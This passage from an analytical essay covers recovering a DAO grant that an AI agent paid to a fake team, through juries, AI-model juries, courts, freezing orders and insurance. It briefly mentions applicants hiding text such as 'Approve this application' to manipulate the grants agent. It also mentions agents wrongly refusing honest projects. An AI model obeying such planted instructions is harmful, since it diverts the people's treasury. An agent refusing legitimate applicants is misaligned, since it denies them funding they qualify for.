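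Kleros pays jurors for agreeing with other jurors, on the theory that the truth is the easiest thing for strangers to agree on. Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, objects that parties rarely go to a jury when the answer is obvious, and that jurors can agree on a shared prejudice just as easily as on the truth. Kleros's jurors also don't debate the case and don't have to give reasons for their decisions, which is partly why Hochgürtel thinks their rulings should not count as arbitration awards that courts can enforce.

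This objection is strongest when members on the DAO's forum have already decided that a project is a scam. A juror who has read the forum may vote "fraud" because they expect the other jurors to. The objection is weaker when the question is narrow and checkable, such as whether the named developers exist. So a DAO should ask the jury whether specific statements in the application are true, and use rules it wrote beforehand to decide what to do if they are false.

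Jurors may also stop reading the evidence if one answer usually wins. Kleros' *Uncommon answers* reports that "Reject from List" wins about 85% of the time in a Kleros court that checks whether people on a register are real. If the same were true of fraud cases, a juror who always voted "fraud" would earn the fee 85% of the time. Ignoring any share of other jurors' deposits, this would be profitable unless a wrong vote cost more than 5.7 times the fee. Large deposits solve that problem but deter careful jurors, who will sometimes be wrong too.

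### When a bigger jury helps

The case for appeals to larger juries comes from an eighteenth-century result by the Marquis de Condorcet. If N jurors decide independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of N. With p at 70%, three jurors are right about 78% of the time, and 15 are right about 95% of the time. If p is only 40%, a larger jury does worse. Three jurors would then be right 35% of the time and 15 only 21%.

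The formula also holds only if the jurors' mistakes are unrelated. The table below shows what happens when they aren't, for jurors who are right 70% of the time. In the third column, the fraudster has bribed one juror. In the fourth, a forged document fools every juror in a fifth of cases, and each juror is right 87.5% of the time in the rest. In the last, all the jurors are copies of one AI model and always make the same mistakes.

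| Jurors | Independent | One bribed | Shared forgery | One AI model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 78% | 49% | 77% | 70% |
| 7 | 87% | 74% | 80% | 70% |
| 15 | 95% | 91% | 80% | 70% |

Appeals are a decent defence against a single bribe, but adding jurors won't raise accuracy past 80% if they all read the same forgery. The jurors need new evidence, such as a reply from the university where the lead developer supposedly studied.

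A determined fraudster would bribe more than one juror. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, a design for a similar jury on the Solana blockchain, calculates the cost of buying a majority in the first round and three appeals. This takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 jurors, so the bribes come to at least

30 · (f + λ)

where f is a juror's fee and λ is the deposit they lose by voting against the final ruling. Schuh's worked example is a $2,000 dispute with a fee of $5. If the lost deposit is worth $200, the bribes would cost at least $6,150, more than the sum in dispute.

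The same jury would not be safe from bribery for the grant in the example. With the 180-day stream, $450,000 would still be in the contract on day 45. To make bribery cost more than that, each juror's fee and deposit would have to total more than $15,000, and few people would risk that much to review a grant application.

Secret voting doesn't prevent bribery, because a juror can show the briber the code that unscrambles their vote. In one known attack, the briber promises to compensate jurors who vote for the fraudster and lose. If enough jurors believe the promise, the fraudster wins and the briber owes nothing. Bribers can also pay the losing side not to appeal, which is cheaper than paying jurors. A fraudster can't bribe every member of a DAO but might try to bribe the one person handling the case, so any member should be able to appeal.

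Votes weighted by tokens are even easier to capture. UMA, which settles disputes for the betting site Polymarket, gives token holders votes in proportion to their holdings. According to Schuh, someone with about a quarter of the votes changed the result of a $7 million market in March 2025. Kleros and Accord use deposits only to choose the jury. This limits a rich juror's influence, although Kleros may draw the same person more than once and give them several votes.

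### Juries of AI models

Some developers want to replace human jurors with AI models. GenLayer, a blockchain built for this, picks five operators at random, and each asks a language model for a ruling. *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* explains that successive appeals enlarge the jury to 11, then 23, 47 and 95, an approach based on Condorcet's jury theorem.

*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (jmlago, 2025), which explains GenLayer's method, claims that copies of one model cast independent votes if each starts from a different random number. That is true in a narrow sense, because chance affects each copy's answer separately, but the copies still share the same biases. If the model is more likely than not to judge a particular forgery honest, polling 95 copies makes a wrong majority verdict more likely than asking one. The author accepts that bias is a separate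 problem, and that the system converges on the majority view of its operators, which may not be true. GenLayer can tell some copies to act as a sceptical lawyer or a financial auditor, which may help a bit. There don't seem to be any published figures on how often its juries are right.

Tests of other AI panels suggest that using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how short statements related to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k models, when the average correlation between their errors is φ, is roughly

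k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

On the main set of questions, the correlation φ between the models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to less than 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the questions right, whereas independent models of the same quality would have got about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions.

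*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar with legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports the closest test to a real hearing. Three models read the same search results and decided how 1,189 real bets had turned out. Voting separately, they were right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best of them alone. When they read each other's arguments and could change their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, because a confident model with the wrong answer often persuaded the others. Deliberation may still improve human judgment, as Hochgürtel argues.

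In Kota's most useful result, the panel's models agreed and were confident on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. That leaves an accuracy of about 71% on the rest, which Kota would send to people. A DAO could handle disputes the same way, but with less confidence. Nobody had designed Kota's questions to fool the models, whereas a fraudster who has already got past one agent has probably written something that will fool others too.

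*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found that the best model agreed with the final decision of UMA's voters in 89.6% of 259 disputed Polymarket bets. But those voters can be wrong, and sometimes there is no clear answer. One of the bets was on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. People had traded over $200 million on it, and they couldn't agree on whether his dark jacket and trousers counted. Grant terms that require an "original" product or an "active" team can lead to similar disputes.

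Many of the models in these tests are now a year or more old. Current ones would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes might be just as alike. Across Kohli's tests, the panel's accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%, but the panel was always worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

### EOS's arbitration forum

Even a jury that is usually right needs people to accept its rulings. The EOS blockchain launched in June 2018 with an official arbitrator, the EOS Core Arbitration Forum. The forum could order the 21 block producers, who process the network's transactions, to freeze an account.

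Trouble began within days because thieves had taken some users' keys and would be able to move the tokens after a 72-hour wait. According to Finance Magnates' *EOS BPs Freeze Seven Accounts Without Going Through Arbitration*, one block producer asked the forum for an urgent review. The Next Web reports that the forum refused to order a freeze because EOS had only an interim constitution, which its community had not ratified. The block producers then unanimously froze seven accounts, although the constitution left such decisions to the arbitrator.

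On 22 June the forum ordered block producers not to process transactions from 27 accounts. CoinDesk's *EOS' Blockchain Arbitrator Orders Freeze of 27 Accounts* (2018) reports that the forum gave no reasons but said it would post them later. Within a week, SiliconANGLE's *$4B EOS blockchain in chaos as community rebels against arbitration decision* (2018) described an open revolt. Dan Larimer, the chief technology officer of the company that developed EOS, said the forum should take no action over stolen keys and suggested that block producers donate some of their pay to the victims.

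The forum kept operating, but by November it had little authority left. That month it returned a hacked account to its original owner, and BreakerMag's *EOS Arbitrator Intervention Raises More Questions From Critics* (2018) describes the ridicule that followed.

Most of the accounts may well have held stolen money, so the forum was probably right about the facts. Its mistake was to say it had no power to order a freeze and then order a larger one days later, without explaining the evidence or what had changed. It also depended on block producers who had already shown they would act without it. A DAO can avoid much of this by having members vote on the arbitrator and its powers before the first grant, and by writing the grant contract to carry out rulings automatically.

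In January 2026, Vitalik Buterin called for new DAOs built to settle disputes. A DAO that did this for many communities would have judges who gain nothing if a particular treasury recovers its money. It would also hear enough cases to publish its error rate, which a single DAO with two or three frauds a year could not do.

### The project's right to answer

An accused project should know which statements the DAO thinks are false, see the evidence, and have a fixed time to reply. The DAO can send this notice to the contact details in the application, and also send a tiny payment to the grant address with a message attached. If the DAO is trying to freeze the money, it should send the notice just after the freeze.

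The project would have seven days to reply and the first hearing would take another four. A 180-day stream left running for those 11 days would pay the project another $37,000. The DAO should therefore suspend the stream without cancelling it, and pay everything owed if the project wins. This would delay an honest team by less than two weeks.

A made-up team probably won't reply. Silence doesn't prove fraud, because an honest developer may be ill or locked out of an account, but the judges can then decide on the evidence they have. The DAO can give the project a month or so to reopen the case.

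Some honest applicants use pen names and will not want to publish a passport to prove they exist. Under Schuh's design, a party can encrypt its evidence so that only an appointed operator and the jurors can read it. A published fingerprint of the file lets each juror check that the operator hasn't changed it. The operator could still leak the evidence, so a party can also send it directly to the jurors.

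A finding of fraud needs stronger proof than a decision to stop paying. Suppose 30% of accused projects are fraudulent and each juror, judging independently, is right 70% of the time. A majority of three jurors would be right 78% of the time, and about 39% of the projects they called fraudulent would be honest. With 15 jurors, that share would fall to about 11%.

Requiring more than a simple majority protects honest teams even better, but it lets more frauds through. With seven independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time, a simple majority wrongly condemns 13% of honest projects and catches 87% of frauds. If six of the seven must agree, those figures fall to 0.4% and 33%. A DAO could use the simple majority to cancel payments and the stricter rule to publish a finding of fraud. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that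 the best threshold can change when jurors share mistakes, so a DAO with an AI jury would have to measure how often its models are wrong about the same cases before choosing a threshold.

The jury should publish exactly what it decided, for example, "The application named two developers who do not exist." A finding this specific gives other communities the information they need and gives the project a definite claim to appeal.

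### When the agent refuses an honest project

A project might also want to appeal because the agent turned it down. This could happen often if the agent is as strict as GPT-5 was in Jansen and Verdot's test.

Appeals against a refused grant don't need a jury, because nobody has accused the applicant of anything and the money is still in the treasury. A person can read the same application and either confirm the refusal or send the grant through the usual waiting period. The applicant shouldn't be able to rewrite the application first, for the same reason that resubmissions need a limit. But if the agent refused because it suspected fraud, the DAO should tell the applicant so and keep the suspicion private until someone has checked it. Otherwise, other DAOs' agents might read the accusation and refuse the project too.

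Members can also appeal against a grant the agent has approved. During the waiting period they can challenge the grant by posting a deposit, and afterwards they can ask for a hearing on any money still in escrow. The same jury can hear both kinds of complaint, but the accuser should have to prove the case in each.

### Who pays, and when a hearing is worth it

Lesaege and colleagues describe one arrangement in which both sides deposit the jurors' fees, the winner gets its deposit back, and a side that doesn't pay loses automatically. This works well against an invented team, which is unlikely to pay. But it is harsh on an honest team that has run out of money, perhaps because the DAO has just suspended its grant. The DAO should probably cover both sides' fees for the first hearing and, if it wins, recover them from the grant.

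Appeals can cost far more. Aragon's *Appeals* sets the first appeal at nine jurors. The side that appeals deposits three times the total juror fees, and the other side deposits twice the total. If each juror is paid $200, the deposits are $5,400 and $3,600. By the third appeal there are 81 jurors, and the side appealing must deposit $48,600. Kleros lets outsiders fund a party's appeal in return for a share of the loser's deposit. This helps a poor team with a strong case, though investors will be less willing to fund a close one.

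Jurors can be very cheap for simple disputes. In Schuh's example, resolving a $2,000 dispute costs $15 and takes about four days, including 72 hours in which either side can appeal. A suspected fraud takes more work, since jurors may have to compare code and check people's identities. If each juror charged $200 and the DAO spent $2,400 collecting evidence, a first hearing with three jurors would cost $3,000. Three appeals under Schuh's rules would add 7, 15 and 31 jurors, bringing the total to 56 jurors and $13,600.

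If a hearing costs H, the DAO has a chance w of winning, and it would then expect to recover a share r of the grant, the hearing pays for itself when the grant is larger than

H / (w · r)

With a 70% chance of winning, this gives the following minimum grants.

| Where the money is | First hearing only | With three appeals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% of the grant is still in escrow | $5,700 | $25,900 |
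| The DAO has paid it all and expects to recover 7.5% | $57,100 | $259,000 |

The $600,000 grant is well above all four figures. But the 7.5% comes from the earlier guesses about freezing, and a jury's ruling might not persuade an issuer or exchange to return the money without a court order. If it doesn't, a hearing held after the money is gone would mainly warn other communities and show what the agent got wrong.

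Even a first hearing costs too much for a $5,000 grant. One reviewer could spend an hour on the evidence and decide whether to stop any remaining payments, and a second could review that decision if the project objects. Since neither would have examined the case closely, the DAO should record only that it ended the grant, not that the project was a fraud.

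## Going to court

Kleros can order a refund from an escrow contract written to carry out its rulings, but a court can give orders to people who never agreed to its involvement, including a company that holds the money. To get a court order, the DAO needs a plaintiff entitled to sue, a defendant, a suitable court and a legal ground for recovering the money.

### Who sues, and whom

In many places an unregistered DAO isn't a legal person, so it may be unable to sue in its own name. The easiest solution is for a company or foundation to sign the grant agreements. The Arbitrum Foundation did this, which is why it could threaten to sue Furucombo. Without such a body, some members could sue on behalf of the rest, but the defendant would then dispute whether those members own the treasury. Since 2024, Wyoming has let a nonprofit DAO with at least 100 members form an association that can sue in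 its own name. Members should set up one of these bodies before the agent makes its first grant.

The DAO may know the recipient only by an address. Some courts, including England's, allow claims against "persons unknown", whom the claimant describes by what they did. The claimant can then ask for an order against an exchange that handled the money. In 2021 the AI company Fetch.ai said hackers had broken into its Binance accounts on 6 June and, unable to withdraw the assets, had sold them to an accomplice far below their value. Reuters' *London court orders Binance to trace cryptocurrency hackers* reports that by mid-August the High Court had ordered Binance to identify the hackers and freeze their accounts. Fetch.ai had lost $2.6 million and still had to prove the fraud before the court would consider returning anything. In the example, an exchange might have a passport on file for the applicant,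 but people who invent a whole team may also have used somebody else's passport.

The right place to sue isn't obvious either, since the applicant could live anywhere and computers all over the world hold the ledger. Choosing the wrong place can lose the case. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes how US prosecutors lost part of a case they had already won before a jury because they hadn't linked the defendant's trading closely enough to New York. Criminal cases have their own venue rules, and a DAO bringing a civil claim can avoid much of this problem by naming a court in the grant agreement. That choice binds the applicant but not an exchange or issuer, so the DAO may need to sue them in another court.

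The DAO could base its claim on any of three grounds, or on several at once.

| Claim | What the DAO must show | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of the grant agreement | The applicant broke a term, such as a promise that the application is true | Somebody must have made an agreement with the applicant |
| Unjust enrichment | The applicant gained at the DAO's expense and has no legal ground for keeping the money | The approved grant is such a ground until the DAO cancels it |
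| Fraud | The applicant knowingly lied, and the lie led to the payment | Proving knowledge, and showing that an agent can be deceived |

Breach of contract is usually the easiest claim to prove, because even an honest mistake breaks a promise that every statement is true. But winning on breach normally just makes the applicant an ordinary debtor, while fraud can support a claim to the money itself. This difference matters a lot if the applicant also owes money to others.

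### Eisenberg and the bots

US judges have recently overturned or rejected fraud charges in two cases where the direct target was software. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the token of a lending and trading service called Mango Markets. He used his inflated position as collateral to borrow about $110 million in other people's crypto. Prosecutors say he never meant to repay it, but Eisenberg called what he did a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a jury convicted him of wire fraud and two commodities offences.

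On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated Eisenberg's two commodities convictions, and he acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved a false statement. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* gives his reasons. Mango had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" created a duty to repay. The software had also measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

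The ruling doesn't establish that anything a program permits is lawful, though some people read it as a victory for that idea, known as "code is law". WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Eisenberg had also traded MNGO on other platforms, and that the court judged those trades by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's code allowed.

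Prosecutors have appealed against the wire fraud acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also noted that people could change or pause Mango's software, which they compared to the programs banks use to approve loans. The argument about the user guide is good, but the judge's point about the collateral is harder to answer, since the price really was what the software measured, even if Eisenberg had caused it.

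The appeal seems to be undecided, and another judge has meanwhile relied on the ruling. In 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from traders who run "sandwich" bots on Ethereum. These bots spot a pending purchase, buy just before it to push up the price, and sell just after. The brothers posted purchases as bait, used an invalid signature to make a piece of Ethereum software reveal the bots' orders early, and replaced the bait with transactions that left the traders with the losses.

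At a hearing described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors said swapping the bait for a sale was a deception, as was the invalid signature. The defence replied that the bait had contained no promise about the order of transactions. The jury had failed to reach a verdict, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), she found that the bot owners' expectations did not turn the brothers' transactions into promises, and that frustrating the "spirit" of a system isn't fraud in itself.

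Judge Clarke distinguished the brothers' conduct from spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing can be fraud because it happens on regulated markets whose rules forbid it, so placing an order there implies that it is genuine. Ethereum had no comparable terms binding the brothers.

### Is an agent that reads applications different?

Neither judge ruled out defrauding a machine. The prosecutors lost because they couldn't identify a false statement, but a fake grant application contains many. In the example, the applicant named developers who don't exist, which is false whether a person or a program reads it. Mango's software didn't require Eisenberg to state what his collateral was worth, while a grants agent relies on what the applicant tells it.

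The prosecutors' comparison with a bank therefore fits a grants agent better than it fits Mango. A person who invents a salary on an online loan form has lied to the bank, even if no employee reads the form. Under the Fraud Act 2006, part of English criminal law, someone can make a false representation by submitting it to a system or device, with or without human intervention.

A defence lawyer could argue that fraud requires somebody to have believed the lie. No member read the application, and it is doubtful whether a language model believes anything. But the members chose the criteria and the agent applied them on their behalf, so the members relied on the application through the agent. A court would probably accept this argument where the whole team is invented. The lawyer could also argue that the agent's written reasons don't prove why it approved the grant, but the DAO can rerun the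 agent with the false statement corrected to test whether that statement affected the decision.

The defence is much stronger if the applicant never says anything false. Suppose the agent counts a project's users itself, and the applicant has paid for a script that creates 10,000 accounts. The count is accurate, as Mango's price was, and the applicant has made no claim about it. A hidden instruction such as "Approve this application" is neither true nor false, and an applicant could say that it merely exploited how the agent works, as the brothers did with Ethereum's software. Other laws, such as those on computer misuse, might still apply.

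A page of grant terms would remove most of this uncertainty. The terms should require the applicant to confirm that every statement in the application is true, that the project's users are real people, that the application contains no text meant to manipulate the agent, and that the team will spend the money on the project. An applicant who bought fake users would then have made a false statement about them. The case before Judge Subramanian would have been quite different if Mango had required borrowers to tick a box promising repayment.

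The applicant might also argue that the agent's approval binds the DAO. In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. Under such a law, a DAO could not avoid honoring a grant just because the agent approved it instead of the members.

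Under the model law, the other party can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. An applicant whose hidden instruction makes the agent pay ten times its usual amount would probably lose the money. The rule is less useful against a well-written lie, because members expect their agent to approve impressive applications. In that case, the DAO would have to cancel the agreement on the ground of fraud.

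### Getting from an order to the tokens

A court can't sign a blockchain transaction without the key. It can threaten people with fines or prison if it can find them, or it can give an order to a company that controls the tokens. If the project's team was invented, the court probably can't find the people behind it, so the DAO needs an order against the company.

Binance's case in Abu Dhabi shows how much a claimant with good lawyers can get. On 18 November 2026, 20 days after the theft, Justice William Stone granted several orders to Nest Clearing and Custody, the company that operates Binance's wallets. They include a worldwide freezing order, which forbids the unidentified hackers from disposing of assets worth up to $6.5 billion, and a proprietary injunction, which protects particular assets because the claimant says it owns them. ITWeb's *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn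 crypto* adds that the court ordered some defendants to hand over stolen assets, and named some companies that hold such assets without accusing those companies of anything.

The claimant can serve the orders over a blockchain, usually by sending the wallet a small transaction with a link to the court papers. This gives notice to someone whose name and postal address are unknown, but it can't make them obey. The notice should have more effect on exchanges, which will find it harder to say they didn't know where a deposit came from. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026) explains that Binance also wanted the orders because some issuers and exchanges require formal legal authority before they release frozen money.

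Even so, the orders didn't settle who gets the money. VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*, drawing on the text of the injunction, reports that 18 named companies may not unfreeze, destroy or reissue the tokens without the court's permission. If any of them receives a conflicting US order, the US order prevails. About $825 million in USDC is subject to both the injunction and a forfeiture case that the US Justice Department filed five days later. Justice Stone left ownership undecided and set a hearing for 1 December on whether the companies should hand assets over.

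An English court order achieved much more in February 2023. A year earlier, a hacker had taken about $320 million in ether from a bridge called Wormhole. The hacker later used some of it as collateral for a loan through MakerDAO, and made the mistake of managing the loan with an automated service from Oasis, a company whose multisig could upgrade the service's contracts. The High Court ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets, and on 21 February Oasis used its upgrade power to move the collateral to a wallet controlled by a third party whom the court had authorised. The collateral was worth roughly $225 million, before repayment of a loan of nearly $80 million.

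The order worked because Oasis had control over the hacker's position, probably without the hacker realising it. Oasis described this access as an unintended weakness. Its other users had reason to worry, because another court could order the same thing against any of them. The case shows that a deceived DAO should trace the applicant through every service they have used, including loans and automated trading, and look for a company that can change the contracts.

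### The frozen Kelp ether

A claimant who finds the money may have to compete with others for it. After Arbitrum's Security Council froze about $71 million in ether from the Kelp theft, the plan was to use it to compensate the people who had lost money. On 1 May 2026, a lawyer named Charles Gerstein posted a restraining notice on Arbitrum's forum. He represented people, including relatives of a murdered minister, who had won US judgments against North Korea between 2010 and 2016 but had never been paid. Investigators had attributed the Kelp theft to North Korean hackers, so Gerstein argued that the frozen ether was North Korea's property and should go towards paying his clients.

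Gerstein's post in *[Constitutional] AIP* contains the text of the notice. The judgments were for $330 million, about $169 million and $378 million. They total $877 million, over 12 times the value of the ether. The notice forbade Arbitrum's DAO to transfer the ether and warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court. Under the New York rule it quotes, a creditor can trigger the restraint by stating that the debtor has an interest in specified property, without a court first deciding whether that is true. The restraint on a third party lasts up to a year, and a creditor who turns out to be wrong must compensate the real owner for any damage.

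Arbitrum's members were already discussing how to return the money, and voting for the transfer had become risky for them. On 4 May, Aave LLC, which develops the lending service where the thief had borrowed the ether, asked the court to cancel the notice. yyctrader sets out the company's arguments in *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*. Aave argued that a thief doesn't become the owner of stolen property, so the ether never belonged to North Korea. It also argued that Gerstein's evidence about who the thief was consisted of opinions from the internet. If the notice stayed in force, Aave wanted Gerstein's clients to post a bond of at least $300 million to cover the harm.

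Judge Margaret Garnett first dealt with the vote. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that on 8 May she allowed Arbitrum's members to approve the transfer to Aave LLC, and protected anyone who voted or sent the transaction. Aave agreed to obey the restraint as if Gerstein had served it on the company. The ether could therefore move to Aave, but Aave couldn't pay it out, and the creditors kept their claim.

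On 13 May the judge declined to give Aave the quick ruling it wanted. Aave had warned that a continued freeze could set off a chain of forced sales, but OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026) reports that she thought Aave had not shown this danger was imminent. She asked both sides for written answers to six sets of questions by 22 May and set a hearing for 5 June. There seems to be no published report of a final ruling on who owns the ether, but the victims did not have to wait for one. Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* reports that other crypto organisations replaced the missing collateral and Aave had declared all its markets back to normal by late May.

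Several of Judge Garnett's questions would matter to a DAO that had funded a fraud, including whether it makes a difference if a hacker's act counts as theft or fraud. In English and American law, a thief generally gets no title to stolen goods, but a person who tricks the owner into handing something over often gets a title that the owner can cancel. Until the owner cancels it, an honest buyer can acquire the property for good. Aave's main argument would therefore be weaker for a DAO whose own agent approved the payment. The DAO should send the applicant a formal notice cancelling the grant as soon as it has good evidence of the fraud, since a delay could let someone else acquire a better claim.

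She also asked whether to impose a constructive trust, under which a court treats the holder of the money as keeping it for the victims. This would usually put the victims ahead of ordinary creditors. She then asked whether Aave or Arbitrum could identify the victims and divide the money in proportion to their losses. Suppose the address that received the $600,000 grant had also taken $1.4 million from other victims, and an exchange froze the last $500,000. The DAO would get 30% of that, or $150,000.

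The creditors' actions are hard to call unreasonable, since they had all held unpaid judgments for more than nine years and North Korea rarely leaves assets within reach of a US court. But if their argument is right, Kelp's victims would be paying North Korea's debts with money North Korea had just stolen from them. Gerstein's firm has tried this before. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* cites a member of Arbitrum's Security Council who documented the firm's claim to frozen USDT from a 2023 bridge hack. The US government was expected to return that USDT to the victims. A DAO could face such a claim too, since North Korean workers are known to pose as software developers under invented identities.

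### When members are the defendants

Courts can let people sue a DAO, and its members may have to pay. In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading service. It served the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. A federal judge in California accepted this method of service and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the court ordered Ooki DAO to pay a penalty of $643,542.

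Members have more to fear from a court that treats a DAO as a general partnership, because each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and some of its large holders. In November 2024 a judge let the claim proceed against the DAO and three investment firms because the investor had plausibly alleged a partnership. A judge had allowed a similar claim against Ooki's predecessor, bZx DAO, in 2023. Gerstein cited both cases as holding that DAOs are partnerships, which Aave's lawyers correctly called "flatly false". At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether the case may continue. The rulings are still a worry for large holders, who might have to pay for years of litigation before a court decides whether they are partners.

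Gerstein's clients are also suing the DAO behind Railgun, a service that hides where payments come from, for allegedly helping North Korea launder stolen money. CoinTurk's *ABD mahkemesi, Arbitrum’daki 71 milyon dolarlık dondurulmuş ETH’nin Aave’ye aktarılmasına onay verdi* reports that the DAO didn't defend itself, and that the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment in March 2026. They also accuse the investment company Digital Currency Group of taking part in Railgun's governance, because it bought $10 million of the governance tokens in 2022.

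A DAO that goes to court over a bad grant could face claims itself. Suppose it accuses an honest team of fraud, and a court awards the team $400,000. Split equally among 500 members, that would be $800 each. But if the DAO is a partnership, the team could demand the whole sum from one member, such as a well-known investment fund, which would then have to seek repayment from the other 499. Letting an agent vote for them probably won't protect members, since they chose the agent and can remove it. Registering the DAO as an association or company usually protects them much better.

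The members might instead sue whoever built or ran the agent, since that defendant has a known name and perhaps some money. The claim will mostly depend on what the operator promised. If the operator promised that the agent would check every applicant's identity against two outside sources, and there are no such checks in the logs, the DAO has a good case. If the operator promised only to run a named model with the members' criteria, it can reply that it did so, and that the members chose to let the agent spend $600,000 without a second signature. A volunteer who published the agent's code for free has probably promised nothing, and most open-source licences exclude liability as far as the law allows.

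Making operators pay for every fraud would encourage them to check applications properly, but they would also charge more and reject more honest projects. A better rule might be to hold operators responsible for skipping checks they had agreed to make, and have members bear the losses from lies that would have fooled a careful reviewer.

### What a claim for $600,000 would cost

The cases above give some idea of how long each step takes.

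| Case | Amount at stake | Time | What had happened by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | 20 days from the theft | A court had frozen the assets; ownership was undecided |
| Kelp, 2026 | $71 million | 32 days from Aave's motion | The date set for a second hearing |
| Fetch.ai, 2021 | $2.6 million | About two months from the hack | Binance had to identify the hackers |
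| Wormhole, 2023 | $320 million | A year from the theft | Oasis had retrieved part of the money |
| Eisenberg, 2025 | $110 million | 31 months from the trades | A judge had overturned the convictions; an appeal followed |

Even the smallest of these sums is over four times the grant. Companies with billions at stake can hire several law firms in the first week, while a DAO may need a vote to hire one. Members should therefore approve a legal budget in advance and let the foundation or guardian spend it.

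It also makes sense to pay for a case one stage at a time. Let C₁ be the cost of tracing the money and getting an exchange to identify its customer, and q the chance that this leads to someone with money within reach. If it does, a full claim costs C₂, succeeds with probability w and then brings in R on average. The expected gain is

q · (w · R − C₂) − C₁

Suppose the first stage costs $60,000 and the full claim another $150,000, with a 70% chance of winning $400,000. These figures are guesses, and fees vary enormously between countries. A full claim against an identified person with money is then worth $130,000 on average, after subtracting its own cost. If the first stage has a 30% chance of finding such a person, the DAO can expect to lose $21,000 by starting. It would need a chance of about 46% to break even.

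The DAO's chance of recovering the money in court depends heavily on whether anybody has frozen it. An invented team probably won't turn up to defend itself, so the DAO could win by default for perhaps $50,000. If an exchange has frozen $300,000 in the applicant's account, the case is well worth that cost, as long as no other creditor appears. If the applicant has already converted everything to ether and moved it to a private wallet, the DAO would spend the same $50,000 on a judgment it would have little chance of collecting, because nobody can find the applicant.

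## Sharing the loss and letting members leave

If nobody can recover the $600,000, the DAO's members bear the loss. Someone with 1% of the DAO loses $6,000. The DAO may be able to pass some of the loss to an insurer or to the agent's operator. It can also let members who want to leave take their share of what remains.

### Reserves and insurance

A reserve fund is of limited help because it doesn't reduce the members' total loss. If members set aside $1 million of the treasury for losses and later use $600,000 of it to refill the grants budget, honest projects get their grants on time, but the members still have $600,000 less than before. A reserve is more useful when a loss would otherwise fall on particular people, such as customers who deposited their own money.

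Lido has a reserve like this for its investment vaults, Lido Earn. Goverland describes a one-time allocation of $5 million from Lido's treasury to absorb losses in defined incidents. The reserve covers only losses above a 1% threshold. After the Kelp theft in April 2026, Lido DAO's *Authorise Loss Coverage Below the 1% Threshold For The Kelp Incident* put the likely remaining losses at 400 to 600 ETH, which was below the threshold. Members had to approve a one-off exception, which nikita.p (2026) proposed in *Authorize Lido EarnETH Loss Coverage Below 1% Threshold For The Kelp Incident*.

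A DAO should work out in advance which frauds a threshold like that would exclude. In the example, 1% of the treasury is $200,000, so the reserve would cover the $600,000 grant but not four $150,000 grants to fake teams, unless the rules add related losses together.

Insurance moves the loss to someone else. If 2% of the agent's approvals were fraudulent and none of the money was recovered, insuring a $600,000 grant would cost at least $12,000, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The price could be far higher, because nobody has good data on how often agents fund frauds, and a DAO might check applications less carefully if an insurer bears the loss. Cover for smart contract hacks probably wouldn't pay, since the contract worked as designed. Ordinary business crime policies often exclude money the policyholder handed over willingly, and insurers sell cover for deception separately, usually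 with a lower limit.

### A deposit from the operator

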